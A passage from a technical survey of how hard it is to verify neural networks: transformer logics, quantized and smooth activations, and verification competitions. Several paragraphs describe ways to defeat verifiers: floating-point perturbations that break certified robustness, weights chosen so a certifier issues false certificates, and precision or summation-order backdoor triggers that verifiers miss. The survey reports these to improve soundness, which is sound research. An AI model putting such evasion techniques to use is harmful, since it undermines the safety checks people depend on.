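The two results are compatible because the formula can be exponentially longer than the network. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate a transformer into LTL layer by layer, writing one formula for each vector that a layer might output. Attention to the most recent best match becomes a formula with "since", the past-time counterpart of "until". It holds when a position with this vector occurred earlier, no position before that one scored higher, and every position since has scored lower. Each vector has polynomially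 many bits, so there are exponentially many vectors and the complete formula is exponentially long. The standard LTL algorithm needs memory polynomial in the length of the formula, and therefore exponential in the size of the network.

In the other direction, every LTL formula has an equivalent transformer of polynomial size. To evaluate "p since q", an attention head finds the most recent position where q is true or p is false and reads the value of q there.

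#### How large the gap can be

To show that the exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable, Bergsträßer and colleagues use a tiling that records a binary counter with $2^n$ bits. The transformer's size is polynomial in n, but its shortest accepted word has at least $2^{2^n}$ symbols. For n = 10, this is more than $10^{308}$.

If a finite automaton accepts at least one word, it accepts one no longer than its number of states, so an equivalent automaton needs at least $2^{2^n}$ states. The shortest model of an LTL formula is at most exponentially long in the length of the formula, so an equivalent formula must have length at least exponential in n. A quantized recurrent network with a B-bit state has $2^B$ states, so it needs at least about $2^n$ bits. For n = 30, its hidden state would need about 134 million 8-bit numbers.

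Transformers of this kind can thus describe some languages exponentially more succinctly than LTL or recurrent networks can, and doubly exponentially more succinctly than automata. The shorter description raises the complexity of the decision problem by one exponential, as it did for the succinct graphs at the start.

### Softmax attention at fixed precision

Real language models use softmax, which behaves differently from unique hard attention when the precision is limited. If a thousand positions share the highest score, each gets a weight of about 0.001, which a format with 8 binary places rounds to zero. A head can therefore spread its attention over only a bounded number of positions.

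Li and Cotterell prove that transformers with softmax, fixed precision, a mask and no position encodings recognize exactly the languages definable in LTL with a single temporal operator, "past". The formula "past p" is true if p held at some earlier position. Even this simple operator takes some care, because a head that looks for p gets no result once too many earlier positions satisfy p. The remedy is a second head that looks only for positions where p holds and the first head still worked. There is only a bounded number of these. In the following example, a head can cope with just one matching position:

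| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head, looking for p | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| p holds and the first head gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head, looking for a 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| At least one head gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last row is correct at every position. The first head fails from position 4 onwards, where there are two earlier matches, but by then the second head is used instead.

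These languages also correspond to automata that never return to a state once they have left it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) explains this by the fact that a transformer keeps its results for earlier positions in a cache, which it can add to but never remove anything from. Such a transformer therefore cannot tell, for words of every length, whether the most recent switch command was "on" or "off", because an automaton for this task must move back and forth between two states. A transformer with unique hard attention can do so by selecting the most recent command.

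In Li and Cotterell's experiments, trained transformers kept perfect accuracy on longer words for every language within the predicted class but consistently made errors on the languages outside it.

#### A lower ceiling than EXPSPACE

The tiling check above relies on attention to the most recent match, so the EXPSPACE lower bound does not apply to softmax transformers of fixed precision. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) translates these networks into past-only formulas of exponential size and concludes that the shortest accepted word is at most exponentially long. Some networks come close to this bound, since a single layer with p bits of precision can accept exactly the words that contain at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. An algorithm can guess a word of exponential length and run the network on it, so satisfiability is in NEXPTIME, but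 the paper gives no matching lower bound.

With unique hard attention, the complexity of satisfiability also depends on how ties are broken. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that it falls from EXPSPACE to NEXPTIME if a masked transformer always selects the earliest of the best matches. The transformer can then be translated into an LTL formula that needs only the operator "past". Satisfiability for such formulas is NP-complete, as it is for formulas with only "eventually". Because the translation is exponential, it raises NP to NEXPTIME, just as it raises PSPACE to EXPSPACE for full LTL.

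A bound on the length of the shortest accepted word also makes testing complete in principle. Henry and colleagues prove that if two fixed-precision softmax transformers agree on all words up to a certain length, they agree on all words. But that length can be enormous. One of their two bounds grows as the number of representable values raised to the power $d + 1$, where $d$ is the dimension of a head. With 8-bit numbers and $d = 64$, this is more than $10^{156}$.

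### Counting without a precision limit

Giving more precision to the attention step alone makes satisfiability undecidable again, even with only two layers. Yang and colleagues consider networks that, on words of length n, use about log n bits inside attention and a constant number everywhere else. A head can then attend evenly to all positions so far and compare how often different symbols have occurred.

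Their proof encodes multiplication in a word. The equation 2 × 3 = 6 becomes

$$xx\;\;zzy\bar z\bar z\bar y\;\;zzy\bar z\bar z\bar y\;\;zzy\bar z\bar z\bar y,$$

with two x's, three y's and six z's. The barred letters are separate symbols that help with the check. At each y, the network tests whether the number of z's minus the number of $\bar z$'s equals the number of x's, and at each $\bar y$ it tests whether the z's and $\bar z$'s balance. Together with a check on the order of the letters, this ensures that every block contains as many z's as there are x's. By joining such words, the proof encodes any polynomial equation in whole numbers. No algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution, so none can decide whether the network accepts a word.

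Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, prove undecidability even for two-layer softmax transformers with no position encodings or masks, which can use only the number of times each symbol occurs, not the order of the symbols. They note that their main constructions also work at logarithmic precision.

A checker can still succeed on particular cases of an undecidable problem. In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) translate programs from C-RASP, a small language for the kind of counting that these transformers can do, into Lustre, a language for embedded systems. They then use the model checker Kind 2 to test whether a program accepts any word or whether two programs are equivalent. Learning a program from examples and verifying it took at most 300 seconds per benchmark. But the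 guarantee applies to the program, and they know of no practical way to translate an ordinary trained transformer into one.

### Models with a fixed context length

A deployed language model has a context length, the largest number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it can process at once. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context length of 100,000, there are $10^{500{,}000}$ possible full-length prompts, but each is short compared with a description of the model's billions of weights. The length limit is therefore effectively written in unary, and deciding whether some prompt leads to a forbidden answer is in NP.

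This remains true if the model generates a long answer, provided that the prompt and answer together fit into the context and the model always picks the most probable next token. Producing the answer then takes polynomial time, so the prompt alone is a short witness. Certifying that no prompt leads to a forbidden answer is therefore in coNP. The EXPSPACE-completeness and undecidability results concern guarantees for inputs of every length, most of which a model with a fixed context length never receives.

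In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that a softmax decoder can simulate any Turing machine with s memory cells if it can summarize its work, clear the context and continue from the summary. The context length needs to be only proportional to s, however many steps the machine takes. The decoder's depth and the length of its vectors grow with the logarithm of s. Almost all the values passed between layers are −1, 0 or 1, and they calculate that the simulation still works when these values and the attention weights are rounded to the common 16-bit format bfloat16, up to context lengths of around $10^{38}$.

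A model of this kind is a succinct transition system whose state is the contents of the context. If the context length is given in unary, verification is therefore in PSPACE, as it is for recurrent networks. It is PSPACE-complete by the Turing-machine simulation, even for a single prompt. If the context length is given in binary, a small network can have an exponentially long context, and verification is EXPSPACE-complete by the same argument.

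Brösamle and Eckstein set the weights by hand for their proof, but they also trained small models to imitate a search procedure for Sudoku. Models that used summaries to keep the context short reliably solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their work in one context failed once the context exceeded a certain length.

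## Activation functions and exact arithmetic

Most of the networks discussed so far use ReLU, but many networks in practice use smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-x})$, rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1. Tanh has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1, and GELU, common in transformers, looks like a ReLU with its corner rounded off. In a quantized network, the choice of activation function hardly affects the complexity of verification. In exact arithmetic, verification is NP-complete for ReLU, but nobody knows whether any algorithm solves it for smooth functions.

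### Activations as tables

An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, so an 8-bit activation function is a table with 256 entries. Looking up a sigmoid takes no longer than looking up a ReLU, so the guess-and-run proof still shows that verification is in NP. A table for 32-bit numbers would have more than four billion entries, so if the bit-width can grow, a fast procedure must compute the function instead. Such procedures exist for all the usual activations. The number format must specify which procedure the hardware uses, because two libraries whose sigmoids differ in the last bit implement two different networks.

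The problem also stays NP-hard. In the 3-bit integer format of the 3SAT reduction, the three functions have these tables:

| Weighted sum | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GELU, exact | −0.00 | −0.00 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 3.00 |
| GELU, rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Sigmoid, exact | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
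| Sigmoid, rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

GELU and ReLU have the same table in this format, so the logic gates work unchanged. The sigmoid becomes a threshold neuron, and with clipping its gates are

$$\mathrm{AND}(x,y)=\sigma(2x+2y-3),\qquad \mathrm{OR}(x,y,z)=\sigma(2x+2y+2z-1),\qquad \mathrm{NOT}\,x=\sigma(1-2x).$$

The sums are always odd, so the ambiguous entry at 0 is never used. A first layer that computes σ(2x − 1) maps every integer input to 0 or 1. Verification is therefore NP-complete for all three activations.

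### Networks without activation functions

If every layer just outputs its weighted sums, the layers of an exact network merge into a single linear map. Verification then means solving a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming does in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange observe that verification still takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded. Ten ReLU neurons, for example, give at most 1,024 cases, each a linear program.

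In a quantized network the inputs are whole multiples of the format's smallest step, so the same inequalities form an integer program. Exact cover is a convenient example. Given some elements and some sets of them, the problem is to choose sets so that each element is in exactly one chosen set. Take the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {1, 3}. The network has one input for each set, between 0 and 1, and one output for each element, which counts how often the chosen sets cover it:

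$$y_1=x_A+x_C,\qquad y_2=x_A+x_B,\qquad y_3=x_B+x_C.$$

The forbidden output is y₁ = y₂ = y₃ = 1. Integer inputs never produce it, because the three outputs add up to 2(x_A + x_B + x_C), which is even, and 1 + 1 + 1 is odd. In exact arithmetic, setting all three inputs to ½ produces it. The network is therefore safe in an integer format but unsafe in exact arithmetic and in a format with one fractional bit, which can represent ½.

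Exact cover is NP-complete even if no element belongs to more than three sets. The sums then never exceed 3, so a 3-bit format is enough. If the format has fractional bits, the input condition can restrict each input to the range from 0 to the smallest positive number, which contains only those two values. The smallest positive number then replaces 1 in the forbidden output. The gaps between representable numbers alone therefore make verification NP-complete for a single layer with weights 0 and 1, no activation function and a separate condition on each input and output.

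Clipping is also a source of nonlinearity. Subtracting 4 from a 3-bit integer x gives −4 for every x ≤ 0, because −4 is the lowest value in the format. Adding 4 back then gives relu(x), though this takes two steps because 4 is not a 3-bit integer. A clipping network without activation functions can therefore compute anything that a ReLU network can.

### ReLU in exact arithmetic

For exact ReLU networks, the guess-and-run proof that Guy Katz and colleagues, the developers of the verifier Reluplex, gave in 2017 omitted a bound on the length of the input. Sälzer and Lange's repair guesses something else:

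1. For each ReLU neuron, guess whether it is active, meaning that its sum is positive or zero.
2. Replace each active neuron by its sum and each inactive one by 0. The network is now linear.
3. Add an inequality for each neuron which says that its sum has the guessed sign.
4. Solve the resulting linear program together with the input and output conditions.

Suppose a network computes the tent function 2 relu(x) − 4 relu(x − ½) for x between 0 and 1, and outputs of at least 0.9 are forbidden. If we guess that both neurons are active, then x ≥ ½ and the output is 2 − 2x. The linear program has solutions for x from 0.5 to 0.55, so the network is unsafe.

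Every solvable linear program has a short solution, so every unsafe ReLU network has a short violating input, which a nondeterministic algorithm can guess. Sälzer and Lange conclude that guessing is needed because of the activation functions, not the input values.

For quantized networks, the hardness comes from both the activation functions and the integer arithmetic. Fixing the sign of every sum still leaves an integer program, which can be NP-complete even without ReLUs, as the exact-cover network shows. In practice, according to Henzinger and colleagues, verifiers based on linear programming handle the two straight pieces of an exact ReLU well but become extremely inefficient on a quantized ReLU, a staircase whose number of steps grows exponentially with the bit-width (128 steps at 8 bits).

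### Smooth functions and Tarski's question

In 1951 Alfred Tarski published an algorithm that decides whether a statement about the real numbers is true, provided the statement uses only addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and quantifiers. "Every positive x has a y with y² = x" is such a statement. He asked whether an algorithm still exists if statements may also use the exponential function. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described a positive answer as a conjecture.

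In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) studied networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic function called NLReLU, ln(relu(x) + 1). They proved that an algorithm for exactly verifying all such networks exists if and only if Tarski's algorithm can be extended to the exponential function.

One direction is a matter of rewriting. The equation y = σ(x) means the same as y(eˣ + 1) = eˣ, so every verification question about these networks is a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. For the other direction, a network has to express multiplication and the exponential function, although its layers and specifications are linear. Logarithms make this possible. For numbers of at least 1,

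$$c=ab\iff \ln a+\ln b=\ln c,\qquad y=e^x\iff \ln y=x.$$

Three NLReLU neurons compute the logarithms of a, b and c from a − 1, b − 1 and c − 1, and a linear output condition compares them. Every formula with the exponential function is equivalent to one that uses only "there exists", so restricting verification questions to that form does not limit what they can express. The equivalence is for the four activations together, so networks that use only sigmoids could still be easier to verify.

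The obstacle is deciding whether a sigmoid network's output exactly equals a threshold. If the two differ, computing enough digits will eventually show it, but if they are equal, no number of digits can confirm it. Schanuel's conjecture says, roughly, that the exponential function satisfies no algebraic equations beyond those that follow from e^(x+y) = eˣeʸ, which would rule out equalities with no such explanation. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that if this conjecture is true, Tarski's question has a positive answer, and *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (2026) gives a new proof. Isac and colleagues note that if statements may also use the sine function and the constants π and log 2, no algorithm can decide them all.

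### Verification with a tolerance

Ties stop mattering if the verifier is allowed a margin of error. Bournez and colleagues define a version of the problem with a tolerance δ, which is part of the instance:

- The answer must be "yes" if some allowed input brings the output within δ of the forbidden region.
- It must be "no" if every allowed input keeps the output more than 2δ away.
- In between, either answer is acceptable.

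This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh, GELU and every other common smooth activation, even for networks with layers of width 6. To show that it is in NP, we guess an input, compute the output to within δ/4, and answer "yes" if the result lies within 1.5δ of the forbidden region. With δ = 0.01, the computed distance is at most 0.0125 in a "yes" case and more than 0.0175 in a "no" case, so the threshold of 0.015 separates the two cases.

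The computation needs extra digits because each layer can magnify earlier errors. If 50 layers each magnify an error up to tenfold, 50 extra decimal digits are enough, which is manageable. For a recurrent network with a step limit written in binary, the same method would need exponentially many digits, and Bournez and colleagues leave that case open.

The hardness proof starts from ReLU networks of layer width 4 and simulates them with smooth neurons. Over a tiny range, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. For example, 1000 tanh(x/1000) is 0.9999997 at x = 1, so one tanh neuron can pass on a value almost unchanged. Four neurons carry the four values, and two more approximate the ReLU.

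Isac and colleagues also prove that any specification combining linear inequalities with "and" and "or" can be reduced to whether a single output can reach zero, because extra ReLU layers can compute a minimum for "and" and a maximum for "or". A robustness check with ten classes then needs one instance instead of nine, in which the verifier checks whether the largest of nine score differences can reach zero.

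A finite number format similarly prevents unequal values from being arbitrarily close. For example, two numbers with four binary places are either equal or at least 0.0625 apart, so verifying a quantized sigmoid network does not depend on Schanuel's conjecture.

### Products and very long numbers

The operations inside a neuron affect the complexity of verifying a quantized network if the bit-width is written in binary. The PSPACE upper bound of Alsmann and colleagues relies on an automaton that reads the numbers one bit at a time and stores only small carries. This approach works for ReLU and for multiplication by short constants.

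It fails if a network multiplies two of its own values, as attention does when it computes scores. In long multiplication, the column for bit i of xy contains

$$x_0y_i+x_1y_{i-1}+\dots+x_iy_0,$$

so the automaton would have to remember every bit of x and y read so far. For billion-bit numbers, that is exponentially more memory than the description of the network. Kovásznai and colleagues' classification of bit-vector logics points the same way, since satisfiability is NEXPTIME-complete once formulas can multiply two variables. A network can output such products and leave the bitwise operations to the specification. In wrap-around integer arithmetic, verifying networks with products against bit-vector specifications is therefore NEXPTIME-complete.

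Smooth functions raise the same difficulty, because a digit of σ(x) can depend on all the digits of x. The NEXPTIME upper bound still holds, but the automaton argument no longer improves it to PSPACE. If the bit-width is written in unary, verification stays in NP.

### When a proof does not transfer

A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic proves something about an idealized network, which may differ from the one that runs on the device. Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, give a small example in which a higher precision does not help. One part of their network halves the input, subtracts the result from 1 and multiplies by 1.5, and the format cuts off extra digits after each step. For the input 1.5, this gives:

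| Binary places | Half the input | 1 minus that | Times 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3, or exact arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The requirement that the output exceed 0.25 holds with one binary place, fails with two and holds with three. A proof that a requirement holds at one precision therefore does not show that it holds at a lower or higher one.

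Giacobbe and colleagues then measured how often this matters for a classifier of handwritten digits. They compared Reluplex's verdicts in exact arithmetic with the true answers for the quantized network on 244 test images:

| Bit-width | Robust in exact arithmetic but not when quantized | Robust when quantized but not in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25.0% | 3.3% |
| 7 | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
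| 9 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Much of the gap at 6 bits appears to come from lost accuracy, since the 6-bit network misclassifies 26.6 percent of these images without any attack. At 8 bits, the exact-arithmetic result is still wrong for about one image in thirty. Quantization can also change properties other than robustness. In a network that predicts students' maths scores, the largest possible difference in predicted score between two students who differ only in gender was 15 points at 10 bits and 22 points at 6 bits.

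#### Floating-point networks

32-bit floating-point numbers are much finer, but their rounding errors can still invalidate a verifier's result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked images that a complete verifier had verified as robust. They dimmed an image until it only just passed verification, and used the verifier to find a nearby image that almost changed the class. Then they added random changes of about one part in five million until rounding errors changed the class. Different implementations of the same layer made different errors, so each needed its own attack image. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) also reports violations for unaltered test images.

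A formally verified verifier can have the same weakness if its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) studied such a certifier, which bounds how fast the network's scores can change and accepts an image if the winning score leads by more than any allowed perturbation could undo. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less. A search at the sizes people usually test found none.

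That changed when an attacker could choose the weights. Murray added a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two steps cancel, apart from a small effect on which neurons are active, and the certifier's calculation stays the same. But in 32-bit arithmetic, numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so adding and subtracting the million introduces rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered network still classified 98.33 percent of test images correctly and the certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. On CIFAR-10, a harder image dataset, at least 370 certificates were false.

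Murray fixes this by bounding the rounding error separately and requiring the winning score to lead by that much more. The new certifier takes milliseconds per image. The choice of activation matters again here, because the theory covers ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh, whose floating-point implementations add further rounding errors.

#### The order of addition

A bound on rounding errors also has to cover the order in which the hardware adds numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ is 0 if the computer works from left to right, because $2^{53}+1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. In the order $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$, the result is 1. Graphics processors split long sums among many parallel units, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

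Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums to trigger backdoors. A neuron that computes $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ outputs 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and its output can make the rest of the network give wrong answers. One of their networks was 98.11 percent accurate at 64 bits and 0.11 percent at 32. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed both the precision trigger and the hardest of three order triggers. None of the eight environments they tried activated this order trigger, but they argue that a sound verifier must cover it because the summation order that activates it is possible.

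If the order of addition and the precision are known, a verifier can be sound by following them exactly. Otherwise, it has to allow for every order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard even for a single sum. Verification is still in NP, because an input and an order of addition for each neuron form a short witness to a violation.

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem because every order of addition gives the same sum, provided the hardware adds the products in a register wide enough to prevent overflow. Giacobbe and colleagues estimate that a neuron with 784 inputs and 8-bit numbers needs 26 bits, and 32-bit registers are common. Jia and Rinard therefore recommend quantized networks as one way to make verification reliable. The verifier must still use the device's rounding and clipping rules, but these are fixed and can be written down exactly.

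## What solvers manage on real quantized networks

A verifier that exactly models a device's rounding and clipping gives a reliable answer if it finishes, but only experiments can show how large a network it can handle.

### A 6-bit digit classifier

In 2021, Henzinger and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind alongside their PSPACE-hardness theorem. Their network classifies 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. It has hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 52,650 parameters with a bit-width of 6. For each test image, the verifier had to decide whether changing every pixel by at most ε brightness levels could make the network misclassify it. Even at ε = 1, this allows up to $3^{784}$ images, or about $10^{374}$.

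The verifier translates the network and the robustness condition into one bit-vector formula for the solver Boolector. Boolector first runs a quick local search for a counterexample. If that fails, it falls back on bit-blasting and a SAT solver. Giacobbe and colleagues had used such a translation before, and Henzinger and colleagues added three simplifications:

- **Fewer cases per neuron.** A quantized activation function has three cases: it outputs 0 for a negative sum, the largest allowed value for a sum that is too big, and the sum itself otherwise. If a neuron's sum can never be negative, for example, the formula omits that case.
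- **Shorter sums.** A sum of 784 products of 6-bit numbers may need 23 bits. The formula uses fewer if the sum's actual range is smaller.
- **Shared multiplications.** If one neuron needs 3x and another needs 6x, the formula computes 3x once and shifts it by one place.

A quick interval analysis first computes the range of each sum. The table shows the percentage of cases solved for digits and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The baseline is the better of two versions of the earlier method.

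| ε | Digits, baseline | Digits, simplified | Clothing, baseline | Clothing, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

For digits, the median time fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. These medians understate the improvement because they cover only the runs that finished, and the new method finished many cases that were too hard for the old one.

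Nearly all of the improvement came from having fewer cases per neuron. Without this simplification, the share of digit problems solved fell from 81.3 to 22.5 percent. Leaving out either of the other two simplifications lowered it by less than one percentage point. With three cases for each of the 96 hidden neurons, there are up to $3^{96}$ combinations, or about $6\times10^{45}$. Each time the interval analysis determines a neuron's case in advance, this number falls by a factor of three.

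The conditions in this experiment are all linear, because they limit each pixel to a range and compare the output scores. Alsmann and colleagues proved this case NP-complete, so the PSPACE-hardness theorem cannot explain why the success rate fell from 100 to 55.7 percent. A more likely reason is that a larger ε widens the range of every sum, so the interval analysis can settle fewer neurons.

### Integer programs and one-bit networks

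Later verification methods use other solvers. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) describes QVIP, a 2023 tool that expresses the arithmetic of a fixed-point network as an integer linear program. The paper proposes translating verification into a problem for Ising machines, special hardware that searches for low-energy states of many interacting magnetic spins.

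Binarized (one-bit) networks suit such methods because each neuron only compares a count with a threshold. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) sets up an integer program whose optimal value is positive or negative depending on whether a perturbation can change the class. The solver can stop once it has determined the sign, without finding the exact optimum.

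Some conditions on binarized networks are easy to check. Suppose a patch of uniform grey, anywhere from black to white, covers a fixed part of an image. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) uses the fact that the sum of each first-layer neuron is then a linear function of the patch's grey level, so its sign changes at most once. With 100 first-layer neurons, signs change at at most 100 grey levels, and the network's output is constant between them. Running the network once at each of these levels and once in each gap, at most 201 times in all, therefore covers every grey level.

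Verification is much harder when every pixel can vary separately. The largest recent test of this kind on binarized networks is part of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Its three networks recognize traffic signs and have between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. The most accurate one classifies 96.45 percent of German test signs correctly. The benchmark has 45 instances, with perturbation radii of 1 to 15 brightness levels and a time limit of eight minutes each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tool found violations in 36 instances and that no tool proved any instance safe. A violation at a small radius is also a violation at every larger radius, so the nine open instances probably have mostly small radii.

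### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 compared 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them (94 percent). It bounds every neuron's value and, when the bounds are too loose, splits the problem into cases. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came a close second.

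The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five of the benchmarks:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved safe | Violated | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Networks built from 3SAT formulas | 100 to 35,000 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG16 (image classifier) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Binarized traffic-sign networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

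When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks, some instances took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the time limit of about two minutes per instance, even though the problem's complexity class has not changed.

The 3SAT networks come from a reduction like the one that proves verification NP-hard. Four tools solved all 100 instances, but the formulas have at most 100 variables.

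The VGG16 results show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some of those instances allow changes to only a single pixel, so most of the network's behaviour is irrelevant. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller but harder to verify, partly because the benchmark's designers removed the instances that simple methods could solve.

#### Following every bit

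Most networks in the competition use floating-point numbers, and many of the tools analyse them as if the arithmetic were exact. Verifiers that model every bit can handle far less. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested general software verifiers on programs that implement neural networks. The verifiers could handle single layers and activation functions, but they solved less than 10% of the instances with whole networks. These instances included 96 networks built from 3SAT formulas, a type that four VNN-COMP tools solved completely. The 8-bit graph neural network that Chernobrovkin and colleagues passed to a bounded model checker had only one layer, with a hidden dimension of 5.

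None of the VNN-COMP benchmarks whose architecture Ladner and colleagues describe uses multi-bit fixed-point numbers, such as the 8-bit integers common on small devices. The competition therefore does not measure progress on the type of network in the 2021 experiment.

A tool for exact arithmetic can still verify a quantized network if it allows for rounding. It can express clipping with ReLUs, since relu(z) − relu(z − 7) is a ReLU that stops at 7. Rounding to the nearest representable number changes a sum by at most half a step, so the tool can add an unknown disturbance of up to that size to every neuron. A proof for the disturbed network also holds for the quantized one. But the disturbances can combine in ways that actual rounding errors cannot, so the tool may fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

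#### Checking the answers

A tool that reports a violation in VNN-COMP must supply the violating input, and the organizers then run the network on it. They do not check claims of safety in the same way, so a false claim is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported all 200 instances safe, 77 more than α,β-CROWN did. We cannot tell from the results whether ACT was right. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, which makes wrong claims of safety hard to detect. On other benchmarks, ACT received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers.

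Rounding also makes violations harder to check. Earlier rules allowed an input to break the input condition by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has had to meet the condition exactly, but the organizers still allow an error of 0.0001 in the output. Networks that use only integer arithmetic would not need this allowance.

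### Hardware model checking

A circuit with memory is a succinct transition system, so checking its safety is PSPACE-complete. Engineers still routinely check circuits before manufacturing a chip. Their tools rely on three main methods, developed over about two decades.

The oldest method uses decision diagrams, which can represent a huge set of states at once. In 1990 Jerry Burch, Edmund Clarke and colleagues reported using them to check systems with more than $10^{20}$ states. The diagrams stay small if the bits of a system depend on each other in simple ways, but they grow exponentially when the system multiplies two variables.

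In the late 1990s SAT solvers became fast enough for bounded model checking, which is good at finding bugs but covers only the first k steps. An extension called k-induction can cover longer runs by also proving that k safe steps in a row always lead to another safe one.

The third method, IC3, searches for an invariant without unrolling the circuit. Aaron Bradley introduced it around 2010, and a common variant is called PDR. For the 64-bit counter that starts at zero and adds two at each step, with the odd numbers as bad states, it works roughly as follows:

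1. A SAT solver finds a bad state, such as 5, whose last three bits are 101.
2. The solver confirms that the counter cannot get from zero to 5 in one step.
3. IC3 drops every bit from the description of this state that the argument does not need. Only the last bit remains, so the single condition "the last bit is 0" excludes all $2^{63}$ odd numbers.
4. The solver checks that this condition still holds after every possible step. It does, so it is an invariant and the counter is safe.

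Each solver call covers only one step of the circuit. In harder cases, IC3 collects many conditions, in a separate list for each number of steps, until those in one list together form an invariant.

#### Competition results

Hardware model checkers have their own competition, HWMCC, which has had 13 editions since 2007 (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025 (13th Edition)*, 2025). Entries typically run different versions of IC3, bounded model checking and k-induction on 16 parallel threads, according to *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025). *IC3-Evolve* (2026) reports that rIC3 won the bit-level safety tracks in both 2024 and 2025. The 2025 competition also added a bit-level track for liveness properties, such as "the pump eventually goes off" (HWMCC, 2025).

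Many of the competition's circuits remain too hard for any one method. *Property Directed Reachability with Extended Resolution* (2025) ran the PDR engine from ABC, a widely used open-source tool, on circuits from past competitions. The engine solved 221 of 324 circuits from 2020 but only 157 of 318 from 2024. PSPACE-complete problems in this field are therefore often manageable, but not reliably.

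HWMCC also checks claims of safety. In 2024 it made certificates mandatory for the first time, for both safe and unsafe circuits. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that the tools produced compact certificates that took little extra time to check. Some safe circuits may have no short invariant, but evidently many real ones do. VNN-COMP's organizers call a similar requirement for neural networks a longer-term goal.

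### The structure of circuits and of trained networks

Hardware model checkers succeed because engineers design circuits to be understandable. A typical memory bit depends on few others, and when a safety property holds, the designer usually had a reason in mind that involves only a small part of the circuit. IC3 can often find such a reason and express it as a short list of conditions, each involving a few bits.

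Trained networks mostly lack this structure. In a fully connected layer, each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, and the weights come from training rather than from a design that a solver could recover.

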